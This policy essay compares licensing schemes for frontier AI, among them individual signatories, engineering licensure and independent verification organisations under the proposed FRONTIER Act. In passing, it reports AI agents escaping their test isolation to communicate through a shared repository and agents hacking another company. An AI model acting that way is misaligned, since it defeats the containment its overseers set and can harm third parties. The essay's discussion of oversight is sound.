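Her answer works for a licence to practise. A board could reasonably discipline an engineer who never tested a model, even if nobody knows how to test one perfectly. Her answer helps less with a certificate for a finished model. Doctors promise to treat patients competently, and nobody asks them to certify that a patient will recover. An AI signatory could likewise promise competent work, as an architect does, but certifying that the model will obey its specification would promise much more.

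### The research exemption

Sharma would not require a licence for research or open-source work. She argues that people doing this work are not building systems for the public, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. She accepts that research may need other regulation.

The exemption is easy to apply to a university department, but at a frontier laboratory it could exempt much of the work that matters. Suppose a team trains a model in March for the company's own researchers, and the company sells a version of it in September. If the licence requirement begins only with the commercial product, the March team can choose the data and the rewards without a licence, although these are the decisions that Sharma most wants professionals to make. She argues that engineers must build safety in from the start because later fixes work poorly.

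Tests can also be dangerous before there is any product. According to the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit software security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. Whoever designed that isolation was doing safety-critical work but would not have needed a licence under a broad research exemption.

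The comparison with medicine does not justify the exemption either. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) recounts how abuses in medical experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and later to American legislation. Doctors who experiment on people therefore work under special rules, whether or not anyone calls the experiments medical practice.

Sharma leaves the definition of "AI engineering" to the licensing board, including whether it covers compiling data or testing models. The board could therefore narrow the exemption, for example by requiring a licence for work on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Sharma dislikes such thresholds because smaller models can cause harm and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. But for a rule aimed only at frontier laboratories, the threshold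 would at least apply before anyone decided whether to sell the model.

### The engineers' position

The National Society of Professional Engineers represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its position statement would apply the standards of professional engineering licensure to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety". It does not exempt research, so it could cover a dangerous test as well as a product. Hardware and software upgrades would have to meet the same standard of care as the first launch, which is stricter than asking an AI Architect to oversee only substantive changes.

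The statement is short and leaves most of the practical details to others. It does not specify who decides whether a general-purpose chatbot has a direct impact on public safety, or which document an engineer would seal. It also does not mention the industrial exemption, the rule in most states that engineers need no licence to work on their own employer's products. Unless legislatures changed that rule, engineers at a company like OpenAI could presumably keep working without a licence. NSPE also has an interest in the outcome, since its members would be well placed to do the work reserved for licensed engineers.

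| | AI Architect | Licence for all commercial AI engineers | Engineering licensure for public-safety AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | The people who sign off certain AI systems | Everyone who builds commercial AI | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety |
| What they sign | Stages of development and deployment, and explanations of a model's decisions | Final approval of a product, if the profession adopts the Hyatt rule | Not specified |
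| Who disciplines them | A new statutory body, with a court for the gravest cases | A federal board and tribunals, possibly with another agency enforcing standards | Not specified; presumably state engineering boards |
| What happens to unlicensed staff | They keep working but cannot sign or use the title | They cannot build commercial AI, but may do research or open-source work | Other technical staff must meet the same professional and ethical standards |

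For a frontier developer, the AI Architect would be the easiest of the three to introduce, because a legislature would need only a modest number of qualified people. Sharma's version would do more for the engineer who notices a problem long before anyone is due to sign, but it would take longer. In 2023, she wrote that governments would first have to pass a law requiring licences. Gosier (2026) interviewed her in October for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into another technology company. She still wanted a licensed profession in which engineers could dissent without resigning, but said that a licensing law would not be a quick fix and that engineers first need ways to meet and share what they know.

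### New arguments in 2026

The comparison with architects has gained new supporters now that AI writes a good deal of software. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, worries that companies will stop hiring the junior programmers who would have become senior engineers. He points out that architects learn to design buildings without first working as carpenters. They train under licensed architects and pass a long examination. He expects future software engineers to write specifications for AI agents and review what the agents build, and thinks they could qualify in a similar way. Bellack is writing about people who use agents to build software, not those who train the agents. But a signatory at a frontier laboratory would also have to specify and check work they had never done by hand, and might learn to do so through similar training.

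*Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (2026), an essay on Pete Warden's website, makes the moral case more bluntly. Structural engineers stamp plans and are personally accountable if a design causes a building to collapse, while software engineers can release code that kills hundreds of people without comparable accountability. California began to require licences for civil engineers only after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. The essay argues that flawed software has already taken a far heavier toll.

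*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests that a credential could cover one AI-assisted way of working instead of a whole profession, or could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Strict liability would be a much heavier burden than an architect carries, and insurers might refuse to cover it, since they commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond ordinary care. But claimants would no longer need to prove what a competent AI engineer customarily does, which would be very hard at the moment.

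*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws largely on Australian law, proposes registering AI systems that draft, advise or transact in a regulated profession. A registered individual would answer for each system, and the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules would extend to the system's work. A solicitor, for example, might answer for a system that drafts contracts. This would put a responsible person close to the client, but nobody at the company that trained the underlying model would have to sign anything.

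### From high-risk products to general-purpose models

Most of these proposals were first aimed at products narrower than a frontier model. Mittelstadt thought it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgement. He suggested first licensing developers of elevated-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. NiFhaolain and colleagues tie the AI Architect role to the draft EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including its requirement for competent human oversight. That requirement mostly concerns people who supervise a system in use, which is a different job from certifying its design.

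The signatory for a narrow system has something definite to check. An AI Architect who signs for a hiring tool can check whether it treats comparable applicants alike, and can require data that is representative of the people who will apply. But nobody can list everything that users will ask a general-purpose model to do. Sharma acknowledges that such systems make the problem worse, because users inevitably try them on unsuitable tasks. Mittelstadt adds that no single person may fully understand a large system, and that problems can rarely be traced to one team member. He therefore wants scrutiny of companies and their business models as well as licences for individuals.

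Supporters of the AI Architect can reply that the proposal already separates development from deployment. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model, the hospital's AI Architect could sign for that use, where the patients are known and the error rate can be measured. The developer's AI Architect would sign for what the developer controls, such as training data filtering, tests on a particular checkpoint and safeguards at release. Few companies develop frontier models, so a legislature could require signatures from them without licensing the whole software industry.

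The developer's signatory would have to answer for some dangers even if the hospital did its part carefully. A hospital can test whether a model reads scans correctly, but it has neither the expertise nor any particular reason to test whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

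## The case against licensing individuals in computing

American states have tried to license people who write software, but very few programmers took part. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates could qualify on experience alone until the Texas board closed that route in 2006. From then until 2013, software engineers had to pass the examination in another branch of engineering to get a licence.

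### From Texas to a national examination

The Texas board had asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help decide what a software examination should test. The ACM appointed an advisory panel in March 1999. In May its governing Council passed a motion opposing licensing "at this time" (reprinted in ACM, 2002). The Council considered licensing premature and did not expect it to make software more reliable.

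*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in the ACM's magazine, explains the panel's reasoning. The Texas board's representatives told the panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety, but the panel agreed that no test could do that. "We do not have building codes for programs," the column explains, nor even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program is structurally sound. Some panellists wanted to help anyway, because they thought licensing was inevitable or hoped it would make the field mature. Most feared that the ACM's help would falsely reassure people that someone knew how to make software safe. In June 2000 the ACM also left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

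NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies went ahead without the ACM and developed an examination, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered in April 2013. Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the examination, reports in *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* that twelve people took it and six passed. NCEES counted 81 candidates in five sittings and ended the examination after April 2019. Its rules require a review when an examination has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017, software engineering had 15 first-time candidates, while chemical engineering had 317 and naval architecture and marine engineering had 55.

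Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's examinations, told NSPE that few software graduates were taking the general engineering examination that comes first. He added that people have little reason to take an examination for an occupation the boards do not regulate. Laplante had written that 40 states required licences for certain software engineers, so the boards apparently had more power than they used.

Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, thinks this history is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. She attributes the licence's failure to limited interest outside Texas, generous exemptions and weak enforcement. A legislature could remedy the last two. The limited interest is only weak evidence about how programmers would respond to a licence they needed in order to work, because they could work without this one.

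### The title "software engineer" in Canada

Canadian regulators focused on the job title. Engineers Canada explains that in most provinces, nobody may use the title "software engineer" without an engineering licence, even if an employer assigned it. Courts can enforce the rule with fines and injunctions. Engineers Canada and the country's 12 engineering regulators jointly restated it in August 2022 (Engineers Canada, 2022).

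Alberta's regulator, APEGA, had already sued Jobber, an Edmonton software company, in December 2021 after the company advertised for software engineers. Jobber's chief executive told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that the company might leave the province. Technology executives complained to Alberta's premier that the rule made hiring harder.

On 9 November 2023 a judge refused APEGA's application for an injunction against Jobber and another company, iStock. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the court held that technology employees who use the title "software engineer" are not practising engineering. The provincial government had introduced a bill that same week to lift the restriction on the title, and it took effect on 7 December. The Court of Appeal later dismissed APEGA's appeal because the new law had made it moot. APEGA (2024) says that only the title "software engineer" is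 exempt and that it plans no further legal action.

Nagendran's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* stresses that anyone who practises engineering at an Alberta technology company still needs a licence. Nagendran, then APEGA's registrar, had offered to let unlicensed staff call themselves "non-registered" software engineers, but the government declined.

A frontier developer could easily avoid a law that only restricts who may use a professional title. OpenAI and Anthropic already call many of their researchers "members of technical staff". To cover them, a legislature would have to require a license for a specific act, such as approving a model for release.

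### The industrial exemption

The fullest case against licensing came from a second ACM task force, on software whose failure can kill people. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, by the task force's chairs, Knight and Leveson (2002), reports that the group met NSPE's directors, as well as regulators and supporters of licensing. Its members, who included specialists in aircraft software and medical devices, concluded unanimously that an engineering licence for software would be impractical and would not protect the public.

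One reason not to license individuals in computing was the industrial exemption, which lets company engineers work without a licence. Federal employees are usually exempt too, so the law mainly covers people who sell engineering services directly to the public or submit designs to a state agency for approval. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had a licence, but only 10% of electrical engineers did. Companies and governments produce almost all safety-critical software, so licensing would have covered some consultants and teachers but hardly anyone who wrote the code.

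Laplante cites an NCEES group that found the exemptions narrower than people suppose. For example, only 11 jurisdictions specifically exempt public utilities. But his figures cover utilities, universities and public agencies, so they provide little evidence about manufacturers, the employers that matter most here.

But the exemption is statutory, and a new statute for frontier AI could leave it out. In building law, a property company cannot avoid the architect's seal by employing the designer, because the building department will reject unsealed drawings whoever the employer is. A law that prohibited the release of a frontier model without a licensed professional's signature would work the same way.

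Such a law may be harder to pass than to draft. In NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026), an association of engineering firms reports that several states have weakened their boards' power to review applicants. It also describes a Florida bill to phase out licensing boards, but does not expect it to pass. Legislators trying to shrink professional licensing may be reluctant to extend it to an industry that opposes it.

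### What an examination could test

Knight and Leveson also doubted that anyone could write a suitable examination, because it would need an agreed and recorded body of knowledge. An IEEE committee was compiling one for software engineering, but it had deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require. Researchers had also done little to establish which software methods worked.

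Frontier AI similarly has no settled practice for writing behaviour specifications. An examination could still cover statistics, experimental design, computer security and the signatory's legal duties. It would exclude people who cannot tell a meaningful test result from noise, but passing it would not establish that someone could judge whether a model was safe.

Every engineering candidate also had to answer questions on chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Laplante replies that a programmer at a water treatment plant might need some of this, and that anyone can learn it from a review course. That is a poor defence for a language model. A separate AI licence would solve the problem, but NSPE opposes splitting the engineering licence by discipline. The present licence carries only the title "Professional Engineer", and holders must judge for themselves which work they are competent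 to do. A board can discipline a bridge designer who signs for software without understanding it, but usually only afterwards.

Knight and Leveson's next objection was that examinations go out of date. They put the usual revision cycle at three years, already too slow for computing, and noted that most states never required further study. Nuclear News' *Engineers called to take NCEES survey* (2026) reports that NCEES reviews the content of the nuclear examination only every six to eight years. If NCEES had settled the content of an AI examination in early 2020, the next review would fall between 2026 and 2028, and candidates would still be preparing for an examination designed before ChatGPT. Such a cycle would suit statistics and professional duties, which change slowly, but material on post-training or evaluating agents would need updating at least yearly, and continuing education would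 have to teach most of it.

Knight and Leveson also thought the exam's multiple-choice format could not measure skill with safety-critical software. NCEES had switched entirely to multiple choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. The format may be changing, since an NCEES committee was reviewing alternative types of question in March 2026. A realistic exam task for an AI signatory might be to identify what is missing from a flawed evaluation report.

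Finally, the examination sets its pass mark at "minimal competence". Knight and Leveson argued that employers short of programmers would never accept a test that excluded many candidates, and that an easy test would do little for safety. The shortage matters less if the law requires only a few signatories at each frontier developer, because the pass mark could then be high. The American Academy of Environmental Engineers and Scientists suggests another solution in the 2026 NCEES minutes. It certifies engineers who already have a licence, after an advanced written or oral examination, much as doctors qualify first in medicine and later in a specialty. An AI signatory could likewise need both a basic licence and a specialist certificate.

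### Hundreds of contributors and one signature

Many people contribute to a large program, and Knight and Leveson asked which of them would need a licence. They listed requirements writers, designers, coders, testers, librarians and managers, and wondered whether someone who uses a spreadsheet is practising software engineering. For a frontier model, the list would also include data contractors, people who write reward rules and, increasingly, AI agents that write the training code.

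Their own description of construction answers most of this objection. They observe that where a state must approve a design, only the person who authorises it for submission needs a licence, however many others worked on it. Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, complained that people who debated licensing often did not realise how few would need a licence. Laplante agrees, and adds that some of the strongest objectors would probably never have needed one. The objection therefore counts much more against Sharma's plan to license everyone who builds commercial AI than against a licence for signatories.

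A smaller version of the problem remains, because the signatory must be in responsible charge of the work, which for NSPE means from conception to completion. An executive who reads a summary in the week before release would not qualify. The signatory would have to follow months of training decisions across several teams and have the authority to overrule them. Few people at a frontier developer could do this, and they are probably the senior staff responsible for releasing the model on time.

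### When courts defer to a profession

Licensing would also change who gets sued. Knight and Leveson reported in 2002 that courts consistently refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. A licence would allow those claims, and some professionals were paying $50,000 a year for insurance. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would decide what counts as good engineering. An engineer might then have to choose between the practice that kept premiums low and the one that made the software safer.

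Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks courts should look at the nature of the work instead of the licence. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless. Under the customary standard of care, the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs, which expert witnesses normally have to establish. This standard lets the profession, instead of the jury, set the level of care. It is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care, contrary to common belief.

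Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that an occupation should have this power only under three conditions. Its practitioners must rely heavily on judgement because the underlying science is uncertain. That uncertainty must make bad outcomes unavoidable, even for competent people. And society must need the service anyway. Surgery meets all three, but hairdressing does not, since barbers seldom injure anyone.

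Architects used to meet the conditions more clearly than they do now. Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, traces how American courts have gradually come to defer less to architects and engineers. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Minnesota still grouped both with doctors and lawyers, as people who work in "somewhat inexact sciences". In 1984 a Kansas court called their work "an exact science". A California court had already preferred a stress formula to an architect's evidence about how far apart builders customarily place rafters. After a stairway collapsed because it contained 14-gauge steel instead of the thicker 10-gauge, a federal appeals court thought ordinary jurors could understand the error. Many courts still apply the customary standard to architects, however. Choi attributes the change to scientific progress, which lets outsiders check much of what once depended on an architect's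 judgement.

An architect's seal is useful largely because a building official can check the calculations behind it, and for the same reason courts have less need to defer to the architect. Choi therefore advises software developers who want professional status to stop comparing themselves with architects and instead persuade courts that nobody can make software reliably safe. But if AI developers won that argument, their signatures would give little assurance that a system is safe, which weakens the case for copying the architect's seal.

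### Why Choi prefers strict liability for now

In 2020 Choi argued that software developers meet all three conditions, but he is less sure about people who train AI models. A single wrong line in a conventional program can cause a failure anywhere, so testing some cases reveals little about the others. In a neural network, similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so a sample of tests is more informative. Its developers also make fewer decisions by hand. They choose a structure, some settings and the data, often reusing what worked before, and training determines the rest. Choi expects experts to agree on baseline standards for much of this work, which would let courts apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

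He does not think the field has got that far. Developers still make many choices by trial and error, and models often do worse in use than in tests. On the first two conditions, he finds the question close but still leans towards treating AI developers as professionals.

Choi's description fits an image classifier better than a 2026 frontier model. Writing a behaviour specification and the reward rules for post-training takes considerable judgement, so the first condition seems easier to meet than he allowed.

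Choi's main doubt concerned the third condition. He wrote in 2024 that AI services were only beginning to enter common use, and that people could manage without them but not without doctors. He also thought it odd to trust an occupation with self-government when many of its leaders were warning that it could not govern itself. Those warnings have continued, but dependence on AI has grown. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* cites a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders in which 48% were already adopting or deploying AI agents. Widespread use does not make a service essential, but Choi's doubt about the third condition is likely to weaken every year.

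For now, Choi would hold AI developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. His precedent is early aviation. In 1938 the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. As aviation became safer and more common, courts moved away from strict liability. Choi expects the same for AI, with courts adopting reasonable care where experts agree on standards and the customary standard where they do not.

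Strict liability has practical advantages over a licence. It needs no board, examination or settled code, and the company that profits from the risk pays for it. However, it works only after someone has been hurt and can prove that the model caused the injury. It also deters less when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, as it would in the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. And it gives an engineer who thinks a release is reckless no professional ground for refusing to approve it. A legislature can adopt both. The United States began licensing pilots in the 1920s, while the law still treated flying as an ultrahazardous activity subject to strict liability.

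### Replies from supporters of licensing

In 1999, Frailey anticipated Sharma's argument that a lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession. He wrote that licensing forces a field to define and organise what it knows, and has a good record of helping fields mature. He dismissed the complaint that a licence guarantees nothing, arguing that a university degree guarantees nothing either, and that medical licensing improves a patient's odds even though it does not stop every incompetent surgeon.

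Laplante opposed licensing as late as 2005. He changed his mind partly after reading a history of American medical licensing, whose early troubles reminded him of the arguments over software. He admits hard questions remained, including which systems the law should cover and which documents an engineer should seal, but says older branches of engineering answered similar questions through experience. He also warns that if computing societies refuse to help, lawyers, lobbyists and engineers from other fields will write the rules.

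Choi's 2020 article partly supports these writers. He thinks courts can apply the customary standard before a field has settled customs, because lawsuits would push its members to agree on which practices are unacceptable.

The software examination is a partial test of this reply. The prospect of licensing led volunteers to write down what a software engineer should know, as Frailey had predicted. But hardly anyone used the result, so it had little chance to improve ordinary practice. Professional standards probably have to be legally required before they change how a field works. That makes the ACM's worry about false assurance more serious, because a mandatory signature would carry the state's authority from the first day, when the standards behind it would be weakest.

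### Positions in 2025 and 2026

None of the main American bodies appears to have reversed its position because of AI. The ACM does not appear to have dropped its opposition to licensing software engineers, and its policy council's 2026 brief on AI agents concerns gaps in legal accountability. IEEE-USA encourages engineers to get a licence, consistent with the IEEE's earlier support for the software examination. NCEES (2025) adopted a position on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying, which is separate from licensing the people who build AI. In March 2026 it was developing examinations in subjects including plumbing and public land surveying, but did not mention software.

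NSPE (2023) has gone furthest, but its call for licensing AI developers dates from September 2023. In comments on a draft federal memorandum, NSPE also objected to relying on voluntary standards and asked for third-party verification, with a licensed engineer in responsible charge. Knight and Leveson had listed independent inspection and certification of software among the alternatives to licensing programmers, but NSPE would combine outside checks with a licensed person who answers for them.

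## The case for licensing independent verification organisations

A government could instead license the organisations that check frontier developers, rather than the developers' own staff. Supporters call these independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each would employ specialists in fields such as biology, computer security and evaluation, so no single person would need to understand a whole model in detail. The legislature would not have to create a new profession or decide who counts as an AI engineer.

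Supporters' main argument is the pace of change. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, an American organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that rules fixed in a statute will not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants the government to set the goal and a "competitive market of independent verifiers" to work out how to test for it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the more modest argument that outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviewers and bring a wider range of expertise.

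### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The fullest American version of the idea is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

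The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties increase with its size, measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a frontier safety framework and, every year, hire an outside auditor, who needs no licence, to check whether it followed that framework.

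A developer counts as "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must have a yearly audit and also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and risk management are good enough. For example, if a company's framework commits it to monthly tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would check that the company ran the tests each month, and the IVO would judge whether the tests could detect the danger.

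The requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a dangerous model but sold nothing would need neither an IVO nor a yearly audit. The Department of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models for less.

The IVO would also assess models that a very large developer uses only internally. This avoids the main weakness of Sharma's plan to license AI engineers, which is that it would exempt research.

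### A licence tied to a method

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant must submit a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and how it would keep them up to date. The plan must also explain how the applicant would prescribe corrective action and check that a developer had taken it, name any subcontractors, and describe its staff's technical qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

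An architect who has passed an examination can choose how to work, within the code and ordinary professional practice, but an IVO would need official approval for its methods before it started. It would lose its licence if it departed from those methods so far that it could no longer do its job properly, or if its plan was materially misleading.

The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. Suppose an IVO detects deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and developers then switch to models whose reasoning nobody can read. The IVO would have to find another method or stop work, even though it had not been careless. This requirement partly answers Knight and Leveson's complaint that licensing examinations go out of date. It relies on the Under Secretary noticing the problem, though the bill provides for expert panels to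 advise on granting and revoking licences.

An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by weighing the model's risks against its benefits. The IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This standard is much stricter than an architect's duty of ordinary professional care. It also gives IVOs a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, which could bury the important recommendations among trivial ones.

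The bill is far more lenient about lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for property damage. People could sue over deaths and serious injuries only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Most organisations would probably refuse the work without some protection, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But the bill would rule out ordinary negligence claims, which architects have to worry about throughout their careers.

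Freedman says verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill they would be accountable mainly through the licence. Section 5, which governs IVOs, sets developers' fines at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, but sets no fines for IVOs.

### What an assessment would involve

The developer must give its IVO prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

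An IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. In each report, it would describe the period covered, the materials and the methods. It would also assess the framework and the developer's practices, identify any failures and recommend corrections. The IVO would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before the government sees it.

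The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO later concludes that new information, including a material change to a model, invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days.

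Models would not need government approval before release, and section 5 would not stop a developer from releasing a model on the day it received a critical report, although regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and could renew the suspension for up to 90 days at a time. A company that violated such an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

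Although the bill licenses organisations, a named person still signs. The IVO's "lead assessment partner", or an equivalent official, must certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. These are claims about the report and the assessors' conduct, much like those an architect makes by applying a seal.

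But the partner needs no personal licence. If the government closed an IVO because of a careless report, the partner who signed it could presumably join another, unless the regulations prevented this. The partner's role comes from financial auditing, where American audit partners are normally certified public accountants with their own licences. Congress could add a similar requirement to the bill without changing much else.

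The IVO would judge the company's safety framework and how it manages catastrophic risk, rather than the model specification, which is the document that most resembles an architect's drawing. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most rules in OpenAI's Model Spec about honesty with users would not matter to the IVO's judgement, but its rule about agents treating side effects as real could, because a careless agent might carry out a cyberattack.

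### The bill's prospects

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but the bill has sponsors from both parties.

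The sponsors present the bill as a measured response. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier developers, had been concerned about the earlier draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she praised the new bill's auditing provisions and its narrower restrictions on state law, but still wanted improvements.

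Those restrictions would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about outside audits of catastrophic risk, so the federal scheme would probably displace most of the rules that state legislatures passed or debated in 2026.

### Opt-in certification

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. A developer that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

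Several state proposals follow the same pattern. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, did not fully advance that year. Under the bill, companies could ask an IVO to certify that they met a heightened standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety, and certification would give them some protection from liability. In June 2026, the bill's sponsor agreed to amend it to work with another bill, AB 1405, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

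An opt-in law is easier to pass because nobody has to comply. It also gives companies a reason to seek certification before regulators have the staff to demand it. But a careless developer could decline to take part, and a company that wanted only the legal protection would look for the easiest certificate. Injured people would lose some of their right to sue in exchange for a check that might have been superficial. The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor, but not the developer, from lawsuits. This seems better because the developer makes the decisions that cause the risk.

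### How closely an auditor has looked

A licence establishes that someone may assess a developer, but not how thorough a given assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses this. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

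One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. A reader who saw that a developer had a level-one audit would know not to rely on it to detect deliberate concealment.

The assurance levels would fit fairly easily into the FRONTIER Act. The Act requires reports to describe the IVO's methods and limitations, but two IVOs could describe them so differently that nobody outside the field could compare their work. The Under Secretary could require each report to state its assurance level, and could require a higher level for the developers with the most dangerous models.

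### State audits and Anthropic's bill

Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law requires yearly outside audits. A further New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add outside verification that developers comply with the state's safety rules. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill allowing the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verification organisations, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions.

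The most demanding proposal, from the Massachusetts Senate, would require developers to hire outside evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI asked the state to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). As of early September, a committee of both chambers had not yet decided whether to keep the provision.

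Another Senate text, from the Massachusetts Legislature, combines a yearly independent audit with a risk report that the developer updates every 180 days. The report must contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. An auditor could then follow and dispute the developer's reasoning, much as a checker can with the calculations that accompany an engineer's drawings.

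Anthropic has not supported licensing the evaluators. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require no licence for evaluators, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic told the site that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough".

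Licensing would slow the creation of new evaluators, and a government could use licences to favour friendly ones. But without a licence to lose, a poor evaluator would risk little except its reputation, and a developer that wanted a favourable report might hire it even if its reputation was bad.

The policy research organisation Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse between AI developers and their evaluators. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators the companies select. The clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and provide funding, so that they depended less on the developers they assess. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its own independent verification organisation (IVO).

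### Plan checkers and inspectors

An IVO's closest counterparts in the building regime are the official who checks the drawings and the inspector who visits the site. Both examine other people's work against a public standard and report or decide on the public's behalf, but do no design work themselves.

An IVO could not take the architect's place without losing its independence, which is part of what makes its opinion valuable. The architect's knowledge comes from being involved in the work, and an organisation that had exercised responsible control over a developer's safety measures for months could hardly give an independent opinion on them afterwards.

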